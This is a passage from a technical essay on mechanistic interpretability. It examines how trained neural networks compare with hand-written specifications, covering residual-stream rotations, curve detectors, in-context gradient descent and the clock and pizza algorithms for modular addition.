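Matching the weights hardly helped on the Pythia models, although a far better alignment existed. This is a reason to doubt that McCann's search found the best alignment. Both teams also report that learning didn't improve on the orders of heads and neurons found by matching weights. Theus and colleagues attribute the improvement from learning mainly to the rotation of the residual stream, which fits McCann's result that refining the rotation alone halved the error.

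Two sets of weights with a low barrier between them can still differ in ways that barely affect the loss. For the bracket networks, the barrier is still more useful than the squared error because the unused heads wouldn't affect it, but McCann doesn't report it. The barrier also has no fixed relation to model size. Li and Shen found a low barrier for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters and a much higher one for OLMo, another language model of about the same size.

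### What freezing the input and output matrices changes

McCann kept the shared embedding and output maps frozen while training seeds 1 to 4. All five networks therefore label their inputs and outputs in the same way, and only the layers in between can differ.

McCann also trained five networks with nothing in common. Their worst weight errors were between 6.8 and 8.6, about 14 times as large as those of the frozen group before refinement. All of the increase was in the output maps for bracket type and depth.

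Some of that increase may be harmless. Adding the same vector v to every row of an output map changes every score by v·x, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. McCann's list does not include this symmetry. Also, 31 of the 40 vocabulary tokens never occur, so their rows in the map for bracket type only have to produce low scores. Subtracting the average row and leaving out the unused tokens would make the comparison fairer.

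Freezing also makes the networks less independent, since the later ones had to fit their layers to seed 0's matrices. McCann shows this in an experiment with steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between the average activations on two groups of inputs, and adding it to the stream pushes a network's behaviour towards one group. A vector that shifts the depth in seed 0 worked equally well in the other four networks, presumably because the frozen output map reads depth from the same direction in all of them. A vector that suppresses the validity flag needed about four times the strength.

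The frozen matrices also complicate the weight comparison. They are identical in the two networks before any rotation, so rotating one network's stream to improve the match in the layers worsens the match in the frozen matrices, unless the rotation leaves their directions in place. McCann names this trade-off as one obstacle to a match.

### Fitting a rotation to the activations

McCann's explanation for the mismatch, the rotation hypothesis, is that transformers of the same architecture learn the same function, but each in its own randomly rotated version of the residual stream. The evidence comes from activations (the values in the stream as the network runs), not from weights.

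To find the rotation, McCann ran two networks on the same inputs and put their activations into matrices A₀ and A_N, with one row per position in the text and one column per coordinate. The orthogonal Procrustes method then finds the matrix R that best maps one onto the other, allowing only rotations and reflections:

```
minimize  ‖A_N R − A_0‖²
A_Nᵀ A_0 = U Σ Vᵀ    (singular value decomposition)
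R = U Vᵀ
```

McCann tested the fit with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse than that. An autoencoder trained on one bracket network scored below zero at every internal site of another. After the rotation, it scored between 0.976 and 0.990, within 0.025 of its score on the network it was trained on.

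To ask whether the rotation is random, McCann measured how far R is from the identity matrix I. The expected distance follows from RᵀR = I, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries:

```
‖R − I‖² = tr(RᵀR) − 2·tr(R) + tr(I) = 2d − 2·tr(R)
```

In a random rotation, each diagonal entry is as likely to be positive as negative, so tr(R) is close to zero and the distance is close to √(2d). That value is 11.3 for the bracket networks (d = 64) and 32 for Pythia-70m (d = 512). The bracket networks with nothing in common were between 10.8 and 11.25 apart.

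For Pythia, McCann compared one public training run with eight others at seven points in the network. The fitted matrices' average distance from the identity was 31.99, and 80% of the distances were between 31.94 and 32.03. Their rotation angles also had the same distribution as those of random rotations. This second test is necessary because some highly structured rotations are as far from the identity as random ones. For instance, turning every pair of coordinates by 90 degrees gives tr(R) = 0.

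The starting weights have no preferred direction in the residual stream, so training is unlikely to put two networks in the same coordinates. The networks would therefore appear to differ by a random rotation even if they had learned different algorithms. Evidence that they compute the same function must come from how well their activations match after the rotation.

The autoencoder scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. McCann also gave the autoencoders random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and they scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A rotation that only lined up the directions of greatest variance could therefore score almost as well as the fitted one.

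A stricter test is whether each direction in the dictionary becomes active on the same inputs in both networks. In the bracket networks, the average correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.51 across sites before the rotation and from 0.27 to 0.74 after it, compared with at least 0.96 within one network. In Pythia it rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. The rotation helps, but in Pythia most of the variation in individual features remains unexplained. McCann also predicts that steering vectors will transfer between Pythia runs once they are rotated, but reports only the results without rotation, which were poor.

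### Can low-variance directions make a rotation look random?

The Procrustes method gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. If the activations hardly vary in some direction, noise mostly determines where R maps it. With enough such directions, most of R would look random whatever the networks had learned.

One of McCann's results suggests that this happens. McCann compared two checkpoints from the same training run of the bracket network, at steps 30,000 and 58,000. The activations had changed little, since an autoencoder from one checkpoint scored at least 0.90 on the other without rotation. Yet at the embedding, the fitted rotation was 10.4 from the identity, not far below the 11.3 for a random rotation. In later layers the distance fell to about 3. McCann interprets this as a real drift of the coordinates at the input.

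A simpler explanation is that the stream at the embedding leaves at least 50 of the 64 directions undetermined. It contains only the token and the position, and nine tokens and six positional features can vary in at most 14 directions around their average. A matrix that kept those 14 directions exactly in place and filled in the other 50 at random would be about √(2 · 50) = 10 from the identity, close to the measured value.

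McCann reports that Pythia's activations before its first layer are also extremely low-rank, meaning they vary in few directions. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports a similar concentration in small transformers with 64 coordinates, where three directions held 89% of the variance.

This explanation is incomplete. If two bracket networks kept their high-variance directions in the same coordinates, an autoencoder would work on both without a rotation, but without one it fails badly. The fit can also return a matrix far from random. Between an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia run, the distance in a middle layer was 16.8 instead of 32. Theus and colleagues fitted their rotation to weights, which avoids the question of activation variance. Its angles were also spread almost evenly.

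The networks' main directions therefore differ, but the match with √(2d) doesn't show that all 512 directions of one Pythia model have counterparts in another. McCann could test whether they do by fitting the rotation separately on two halves of the data. The two fits would agree on directions that the data determine, but not on directions fitted to noise.

### Differences that no symmetry removes

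All the symmetries in the table leave attention patterns unchanged, apart from the order of the heads. So if two networks with one head per layer attend to different positions, no combination of these symmetries can turn one into the other.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues show that different weights can compute the same function in networks trained on brackets. Their two-layer networks continue correctly nested strings of limited depth. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to identify the most recent opening bracket that is still open. A natural guess is that the second layer attends to that bracket, as if reading the top of a stack.

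Their theorem constrains the attention much less. It assumes that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer can then be right on strings of every length only if the two brackets in each matched pair make contributions to the head's output that cancel out. Each bracket contributes its attention weight times a value vector, and the value vector doesn't depend on which position is attending. The ratio of the two attention weights must therefore be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. If `)` gets twice as much attention as its `(` from one closing bracket, it must get twice as much from all of them, and its value vector must be half as long and point the other way.

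The proof adds matched pairs to a string. After `[` and any number of `()` pairs, the next closing bracket must still be `]`. If each pair left a remainder r, n pairs would add n·r to the head's output. Normalization rescales this sum, so for large n only the direction of r would remain. The network could then no longer distinguish strings starting with `[` from strings starting with `{`.

The condition is also sufficient, given suitable embeddings and a large enough MLP after the attention. Uniform attention meets it with a ratio of 1, which is how the depth counter's +1 and −1 cancel. So a network can solve the task perfectly with attention that doesn't reflect the nesting. A second theorem shows that in networks that are nearly optimal on strings of length N, the remainder can be nonzero but must shrink in proportion to 1/N.

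Wen and colleagues then trained networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97% accuracy on closing brackets, but most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack. On one test string, the average squared difference between the patterns of 40 training runs was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Much of this variety comes from the first layer. When they fixed its output to one encoding of bracket type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, although other encodings and learning rates still led to different patterns.

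The balance condition described the networks better than any particular pattern did. Networks that violated it more were less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Adding a training penalty for predictions that change when matched pairs precede the string reduced the violations and improved accuracy on the long strings. A specification based on matched pairs canceling could therefore hold for many training runs, while one that requires a particular head to find the last open bracket would be wrong about most of them.

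Training can also find a different order of steps from the one a person would write down. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a transformer has to restore a scrambled string, given the permutation that scrambled it. They prove that a causal transformer without MLPs can't do this for their input format, because some symbols have to move to earlier positions. Without the causal restriction, two layers are enough, and their proof gives the weights.

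For example, suppose the original is `cat`, the scrambled string is `atc`, and the permutation is 2, 3, 1, which gives the original position of each letter. The two solutions use the first layer differently:

| | First layer | Second layer, for position 1 of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the proof | copies each number to its letter, so `c` receives the label 1 | finds the letter with the label 1 |
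| Trained weights | copies each letter to its number, so 1 receives the label `c` | finds the number 1 and reads its label |

Both return `c`. The trained network's average squared error was about 0.00015, compared with 2.5 for guessing, so the proof's construction would have passed an output test as a description of the network. The difference is immediately visible in the weights, because this simplified architecture writes each layer's output to separate coordinates and leaves little room for rotations.

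### Comparing invariants instead

One response to this variety is to compare only quantities that stay the same under a change of coordinates. Schiffman looks for what he calls an algorithmic core, a small set of directions in which the activations vary and to which the output responds strongly. To test a core, he keeps only those directions and checks that the network still works, then removes them and checks that it fails. He then fits a matrix A that predicts the core's next state from its current one, and compares the eigenvalues of these matrices across networks.

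Eigenvalues are useful because a change of coordinates preserves them. A change of coordinates V turns A into VAV⁻¹, and if Av = λv, then (VAV⁻¹)(Vv) = λ(Vv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of VAV⁻¹.

In one experiment, three small transformers learned to predict a sequence with four states. At each step, the sequence stays in its state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next. The similarity between the networks' weights was almost zero, which means little by itself because a randomly rotated copy of a network would also have almost zero similarity to the original. Each network had a core of three directions. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, close to the best possible 75%, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The cores of different networks were nearly perpendicular, but their eigenvalues closely matched those of the process that generated the data. To two decimals,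 all three cores had the same complex pair as the process, 0.75 ± 0.25i. Their remaining eigenvalue was between 0.48 and 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the process.

The result is good evidence that all three networks store the same information, but weaker evidence that they process it with the same algorithm. The matrix A describes how the core changes as the sequence advances, and the data determine how the sequence advances. So any core that cleanly stores the current token would have these eigenvalues, whatever the network does with the token afterwards.

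Schiffman's controls show that comparing cores can easily mislead. Canonical correlation finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose values rise and fall together. Even between two random sets of three directions, the highest correlation was 0.89. Only the third correlation clearly distinguished real cores (0.95) from random directions (0.16).

Schiffman also trained transformers to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 53. Here A describes the effect of adding 1. Doing this 53 times leads back to the starting number, so every eigenvalue of A should satisfy λ⁵³ = 1 and lie on a circle of radius 1. The fitted eigenvalues moved onto this circle when the networks began to answer unseen problems correctly.

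Each pair of eigenvalues corresponds to a rotation with its own frequency. A single frequency is enough for the task, but the networks used several of the 26 possible frequencies at once, and the selection differed between networks. With continued training, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of frequencies approached 26. When Schiffman turned off weight decay after the networks had learned the task, the cores stayed small.

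Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so spreading a signal over many frequencies reduces the penalty. If the total strength must be 1, one frequency gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while 26 equal ones give 26 · (1/26)² = 1/26. The frequencies a network uses therefore depend partly on how long it trains, even if it gives the same answers throughout.

All these networks represent numbers as rotations. That shared property is too coarse to identify the algorithm a network uses, because researchers know two different algorithms for modular addition that both use rotations. A more detailed invariant could distinguish them, but too much detail would also separate networks that do the same thing.

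The bracket network's useful invariants include its attention patterns and the sizes of each head's W_QᵀW_K and W_O·W_V products. In seed 0, the depth counter has a small QK product and a large OV product (30.16). Checking whether the other seeds also have such a head would take minutes and wouldn't require searching for the best alignment.

### What a weight match proves

When two networks' weights match, the match proves more than any other test. If the weights are equal after alignment, the networks agree on every input, including strings of untested lengths, and respond identically to every matching intervention. Tests of outputs and swaps can only sample these inputs and interventions.

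The match has to cover all the weights. McCann's decoy differs from the intact network in only one matrix, and Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers with different functions can share any chosen weight matrix if both come from pruning the same large random network. An approximate match is also weaker, because later layers can magnify small errors. For example, the two-neuron step for depth multiplies them by 63.

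A failed match is much harder to interpret than a successful one, because the search may have missed the best alignment, the differences may be in parts that the network doesn't use, or the algorithms may really differ.

McCann's first hand-written specification has too few possible activation patterns to match the trained layer, and enlarging it wouldn't help. Theus and colleagues note that a ReLU neuron can be split into several copies that divide its output weights among them, without changing the function. The specification's 15 neurons could therefore be expanded to the size of a trained layer. But all copies of a neuron switch on together, so the number of possible patterns would stay too small. No alignment could have made the weights agree, even if the specification had been right about every value the network computes.

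## Hand constructions checked against trained networks: curves, regression and modular addition

Hand constructions have matched trained networks more closely on a few other tasks than on McCann's brackets. The best-known cases are curve detection in images, linear regression from examples in the input, and modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The image network and some of the addition networks aren't transformers, so fewer symmetries complicate the comparison.

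### Curve detectors in an image network

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that classifies images. Each neuron takes input from a small patch, and the network applies the same weights at every place in the image. Ten of its neurons respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced how the network builds these neurons out of simpler ones. Chris Olah, a co-author, then wrote his own version of the curve neurons without looking at the original weights.

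In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah calls this a "clean room reimplementation" and says it has hundreds of neurons over five layers. A small Python program filled in its roughly 50,000 weights.

The program could be small because the same rule applies at every stage. The first layer detects edges at various angles. Later layers combine edges into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. At each stage, a detector gives positive weights to the simpler shapes that lie along its outline. In a simplified version on a 3 × 3 grid, these are the line detectors that would excite two of the curve neurons:

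```
arch             turned 90° clockwise
.  —  .          .  \  .
/  .  \          .  .  |
.  .  .          .  /  .
```

The second grid is a rotated copy of the first, including its lines. A program therefore needs only the rule for one orientation and a loop over angles. Rotation reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50. Olah adds in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that early curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite one.

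Cammarata and colleagues showed both sets of neurons artificial images of curves. The hand-written neurons responded approximately as the natural ones do over a range of radii and orientations. This neuron-by-neuron comparison was possible because InceptionV1 has no residual stream to rotate. Its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so mixing a curve detector with its neighbours would change what the network computes.

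The hand-written neurons are less robust to colour and texture than the original neurons. Tests that vary only a curve's radius and orientation can't reveal this gap. Similar responses to drawn curves also don't show that the rest of InceptionV1 could work with the new neurons. The specification covers how the network assembles a shape, but not everything the original neurons do to recognize that shape in a photograph.

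The test was also only partly independent. Olah didn't consult the trained weights while writing his own, but he and his colleagues had spent a long time studying the circuit. The result is good evidence that they had understood what they saw, but weaker evidence that someone who knew only the task would have written the same thing.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the orientations single neurons cover. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reinterprets both the neurons and the autoencoder's features as fragments of one feature, the curve's orientation, which the network stores as a closed loop. A group of directions that stays active at every orientation reconstructs the whole loop.

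When the curve turns through a full circle, this group's activity splits into waves that repeat once, twice or more often per turn. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues noticed that the responses of some families of curve neurons repeat after 180° instead of 360°. According to *Structuring Sparsity*, these neurons respond to the wave that repeats twice per turn. The hand-written circuit can still describe the ten neurons' responses correctly, but a list of ten detectors is no longer the best description of how the layer stores orientation.

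The stages do not seem to be unique to InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a detector for the upper half of a curve in a vision transformer. Colour contrasts again form lines, lines form simple curves, and simple curves combine with more lines to form a more complex curve detector. This is only one circuit, and nobody predicted it from Olah's weights, but it suggests that a specification of the stages can carry over to a very different architecture.

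### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

A language model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. In a simplified version, a transformer receives pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) produced by an unknown linear rule y = wx, followed by a new x, and has to predict the corresponding y.

One way to find w is gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. It starts from a guess w₀ and moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the change is

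`Δw = (η/N) · Σ_i (y_i − w₀ x_i) · x_i`

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote weights with which a single attention head performs exactly this step. They departed from the standard transformer in one respect: they left out the softmax, so a position's score is directly the weight it gets. This is called linear attention.

Suppose that x and y are single numbers and that w₀ is 0. Every example is a token (x, y), and the question is a token (x, 0). The matrices are then

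```
W_Q = W_K = [ 1  0 ]    W_V = [ 0   0 ]    W_O = (η/N) · [ 1  0 ]
            [ 0  0 ]          [ 0  -1 ]                  [ 0  1 ]
```

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3, and η = 0.2, the head scores each example by multiplying its x by the new x, which gives 3 and 6. The values it copies are −2 and −4. Their weighted sum is 3 · (−2) + 6 · (−4) = −30, and W_O multiplies this by 0.1. The question token changes from (3, 0) to (3, −3), and a final map flips the sign, so the prediction is 3. Gradient descent gives the same result, since Δw = 0.1 · (2 · 1 + 4 · 2) = 1 and 1 · 3 = 3.

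The correct answer is 6, so one step goes halfway. The head also updates the examples to (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their y values are now what remains after subtracting the new w's predictions. A second layer with the same weights uses these updated examples to move the prediction to 4.5.

### How closely the trained attention layer matched

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on problems with ten examples each, where x has ten coordinates between −1 and 1. Every problem had a new random rule. They chose the best learning rate for their construction, then compared the construction with the trained layer on 10,000 problems.

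The two layers' predictions agreed almost exactly, and so did their average errors. Their sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when the new x changes, also pointed in almost the same direction. Because both predictions are linear in the new x, these sensitivities are the rules that the layers computed from the examples.

Two different algorithms could in principle infer the same rule, so comparing the weights is a further check. As in any attention head, only the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O·W_V matter. Without a softmax, multiplying one product by a constant and dividing the other by it also leaves the output unchanged. After von Oswald and colleagues corrected for that constant, the trained products visibly had the form of the construction. Averaging the trained and constructed products gave a layer with the same error as the trained layer and the constructed one.

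McCann's search had to consider rotations of the whole residual stream. Here a single scale factor was enough, because the tokens go into the layer without a learned embedding and the task therefore fixes which coordinates hold x and which hold y.

The construction also correctly predicted where the trained layer fails. Its learning rate suits inputs between −1 and 1 but is too large for bigger ones. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled up the inputs, the constructed and trained layers got worse at the same rate. They also applied each layer 50 times in a row, which had never been done in training. Without a correction, both errors soon grew out of control. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, both errors fell steadily and in step.

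This close match has a theoretical reason. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites a proof by Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma that one step of gradient descent is the best that one layer of linear attention can do. The paper itself, by Ahn and colleagues, covers a more general case in which, according to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), the best layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix so that some directions get larger steps than others.

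In the experiment by von Oswald and colleagues, all ten coordinates of x had the same distribution, symmetric around zero. This gave no reason to favour any direction, so the preconditioning matrix was a multiple of the identity, and plain gradient descent was the right specification for their data. If some coordinates had varied more than others, a layer trained to the optimum would have differed from plain gradient descent.

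### Deeper layers, softmax and separate tokens

With more layers, the trained networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore extended the specification. In their variant, GD++, every layer also changes the inputs:

`x_j ← (I − γ X Xᵀ) x_j`

Here the columns of X are the examples' inputs, and γ is one more number to tune. The extra step is meant to bring the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, which measure how much the inputs spread in each direction, closer together. Suppose they are 4 and 1. A learning rate that is right for the second direction is too large for the first, so no single rate suits both. With γ = 0.1, the extra step changes the eigenvalues to 4 · 0.6² = 1.44 and 1 · 0.9² = 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so the next step of gradient descent can make progress in both directions.

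GD++ closely matched a network that applies the same layer twice, and averaging the weights worked again. For a network with five different layers, von Oswald and colleagues tuned GD++ with a learning rate and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. Its predictions then matched the network's almost perfectly on familiar inputs and less well far outside the training range. Averaging the weights no longer worked, because scale factors in one layer can compensate for those in another and the simple correction doesn't undo this. A better alignment might show that the weights match, but the evidence for the deeper networks comes mostly from comparing outputs.

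GD++ also differs as evidence from the one-layer construction because it was not a prediction made in advance. Its designers introduced it after plain gradient descent had failed to match the network, and fitted its ten numbers to the network's performance. It could still have failed to match, since ten numbers are few compared with the network's weights.

Restoring the softmax weakened the match. A single softmax head couldn't do as well as one step of gradient descent, but two heads came close. For small scores z, the softmax gives weights roughly proportional to 1 + z, while the construction needs z alone. If a second head computes 1 − z and the layer subtracts it, 2z is left. The trained heads had nearly this form, with opposite signs in the corresponding places.

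The construction also simplifies the input format by putting each x and its y in the same token, whereas a language model doesn't receive a question and its answer in one token. When von Oswald and colleagues put x and y in separate tokens and trained two layers, the model performed like one step of gradient descent instead of two. The first layer had learned to copy each y into the token of its x, which gave the second layer the format that the construction assumes. This model took about ten times as long to train and worked only with a softmax in the first layer.

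*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), by Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, presented another construction at almost the same time. It uses a chain of layers with MLPs to perform one gradient descent step on one example. Von Oswald and colleagues note that training might not find weights like these, even though trained transformers perform like gradient descent on the task. According to Shen, Mishra and Khashabi's account of the same work, only small models behaved like gradient descent, and larger ones were closer to the exact least-squares solution.

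### Does the construction describe language models?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the constructions, and the networks trained on regression problems, support only the claim that some transformer weights perform gradient descent on a given task, not the claim that an ordinary language model's weights do so on any task. Those networks were trained only on sequences of examples from a single family of tasks, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text.

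One of their objections is that the construction's W_O contains η/N, so it depends on the number of examples and becomes infinite when there are none. A language model has to handle any number of examples. This objection is sound, although a softmax already does much of the averaging by dividing by the sum of the exponentiated scores.

Their argument from sparsity is less convincing. They calculate that in a model with the embedding size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries of W_Q and W_K to be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But rotating the residual stream would fill the construction's matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what it does, so counting zeros can't distinguish the construction from a real model. Comparing the ranks of the matrices would be fairer, because rotation preserves rank.

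Shen and colleagues also point to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, since it only adds up the examples' contributions. But when they gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news headlines in ten different orders, its answers changed noticeably, and more than when the model learned from the same examples by two common variants of gradient descent. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, but not every multi-layer version. In a causal transformer, each example can be updated only from the ones before it, so later layers can depend on the order too.

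In their main experiment, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples and compared it with the original model, which had the same examples in its input. The two differed in accuracy and in which ten next tokens they considered most likely. Their overlap was smaller than that between two runs of in-context learning with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data:

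| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (entailment) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (entailment) | 36% | 65% |

Fine-tuning on 512 examples came close to what in-context learning achieves with a few. This is strong evidence that in-context learning isn't equivalent to fine-tuning the model, but weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues, whose construction leaves the transformer's weights unchanged and updates a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only the W_V matrix of one layer. That didn't match in-context learning either, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search all the places where such an inner model might be.

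*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticizes the constructions for depending on linear regression and on tokens that combine each input with its label. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to softmax attention and classification, using gradient descent in a space of similarities between inputs. The construction accurately specifies one layer of linear attention trained on regression, but it is still a hypothesis about language models, since neither paper establishes what a model trained on ordinary text does.

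### A formula for modular addition

Schiffman's transformers learned addition modulo p for p = 53. When p is 12, this works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. Small networks learn this task well, often after a long period of only memorizing the training examples, and several researchers have worked out how they do it.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives the weights as formulas. His network has no attention. The input has one coordinate for each possible first number n and one for each possible second number m. Each hidden neuron adds its two input weights and squares the sum, and the output layer computes a score for every possible answer q. Neuron k has these weights:

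```
for the first number n:    cos(2πkn/p + φ₁)
for the second number m:   cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)
for the answer q:          cos(2πkq/p + φ₃),   where φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃
```

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random and differ from neuron to neuron. Write A, B and C for the three angles. The neuron computes (cos A + cos B)², which contains the product

`2 · cos A · cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)`

Multiplying the first of these waves by the output weight cos C gives, among other terms, half of cos(A + B − C). Because φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, the phases cancel, and cos(A + B − C) equals cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p). When q is the correct answer, this cosine is 1 for every neuron, so the contributions add up. For a wrong answer, the waves cancel. With p = 5 and an answer that is off by one, the five frequencies contribute 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which sum to 0.

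All the other terms keep a random phase, so they cancel only partly. A sum of N waves with random phases is typically about √(N/2) in size. For 100 neurons that is about 7, while the useful waves would sum to 100. For 10,000 neurons it is about 71, while the useful waves would sum to 10,000. Once all the frequencies are present, extra neurons therefore only reduce the noise relative to the signal.

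### The formula beside trained networks

Gromov trained networks of this kind on about half of all pairs for p = 97. The trained weights were periodic, with the frequencies in the formula. For each neuron, he measured the phases and calculated φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃, which should be 0. The values clustered around 0 with both AdamW and plain gradient descent, more tightly with AdamW.

The formula leaves the phases open, so the specification describes a family of networks, and the test is whether the trained network belongs to it. He didn't subtract the formula's weights from the trained ones, which would have been pointless because even two networks built from the formula have very different weights if their random phases differ. Like Schiffman's comparison of eigenvalues, this test needs no search for the best alignment.

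The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula, because training can adjust the phases to cancel the noise better than random phases do. The formula's activations also contain weak traces of the unwanted terms, such as one for n − m, which the trained networks had suppressed. But the trained weights were less purely periodic than the formula's. Gromov measured this with the inverse participation ratio, which is 1 if a neuron's weights contain a single frequency and 1/4 if four frequencies share them equally. The trained networks scored lower than the formula, though more data and longer training narrowed the gap.

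Later work has removed some of the approximation. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) constructs weights whose unwanted terms cancel exactly, using at most 4p hidden neurons if p is odd (388 for p = 97). *To grok or not to grok* (2023) restates the argument about random phases. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) trained a network with 5,000 neurons to add four numbers modulo 11 and found weights "qualitatively similar" to the corresponding formula.

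Gromov's solution also works for n² + m², because the first layer can apply a separate function to each number before adding. It works less well for (n + m)², where the output layer has to undo the square. Most squares have two roots, and the formula uses one of them, so it is right only about half of the time. The trained network's activations show both roots. Using the sum of the two roots' waves as output weights would presumably repair the formula, and inspecting the trained network could have led to this correction.

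Gromov's networks learned multiplication, but he had no formula for it. On n³ + nm² + m, the networks never got more than 1% of the unseen cases right. It is easy to prove that a network has learned one of these functions, since one can check every pair of inputs, but explaining the network still depended on someone finding the right formula.

### The clock and the pizza

Gromov's networks square their sums, which gives them a product of two cosines without further effort. Transformers have to obtain it in some other way. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered one-layer transformers trained on modular addition and found an algorithm that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the clock. It places each number on a circle, at the angle 2πk/p times the number, and adds the angles of a and b. The score for an answer c is

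`clock: cos(w(a + b − c))`, with w = 2πk/p

Adding angles this way requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention can do. To test what happens when it can't, Zhong and colleagues trained two networks with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one in which every position always gets the same attention. Both learned the task.

The second network used a different algorithm. It also places the numbers on circles, but then it takes the midpoint between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line. The lines cut the circle into slices, from which the pizza algorithm gets its name. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The score is

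`pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))`

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The scores below are for the correct answer on an ordinary clock face (p = 12, k = 1), for four pairs that each add up to 2.

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. Every line passes through the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't be used to determine which answer is right. The trained network handles this by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. The network also had three weaker circles arranged to help with exactly the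 opposite pairs. It reached 100% with all six circles, while the clock network needed only three.

The two formulas show how easily a researcher could accept a wrong specification. For each circle of the constant-attention network, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in all 205,379 scores each formula explains. The pizza formula explained more than 99%, while the clock formula explained about 75% even though the network doesn't use the clock algorithm. Scores that followed the pizza formula exactly would still have a correlation of about 0.90 with the clock formula. A researcher who knew only the clock might have attributed the remaining variation to noise, especially because both networks had the circles that the clock predicts.

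Two other measurements separate the algorithms more clearly. The first tests whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference between a and b, as it should in the pizza algorithm. The second tests whether small changes to a and to b have the same effect on the scores. The average similarity of the two effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. Both measurements test for properties that one formula implies and the other excludes, which a general measure of fit does not do.

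Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between the two extremes. As attention became less constant, one-layer networks changed from pizza to clock, and wider networks changed only when attention was even less constant. Some networks in between may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Many networks used neither algorithm and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the researchers' strict criterion for circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' algorithms for later study.

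So the clock was a correct specification of the networks that Nanda and colleagues had examined, but not of networks that gave the same answers on the same task and differed in a single setting.

### A transformer written for Casper's challenge

In 2023, interpretability researcher Stephen Casper published a challenge to explain a one-layer transformer that assigns 0 or 1 to each pair of numbers (x, y) from 0 to 112. The correct labels come from a short program with three inequalities and a remainder after division by 8. Plotted as an image, they form black and white areas with curved edges, and each row has its own pattern. The network learned from about half the pairs and made mistakes along the edges.

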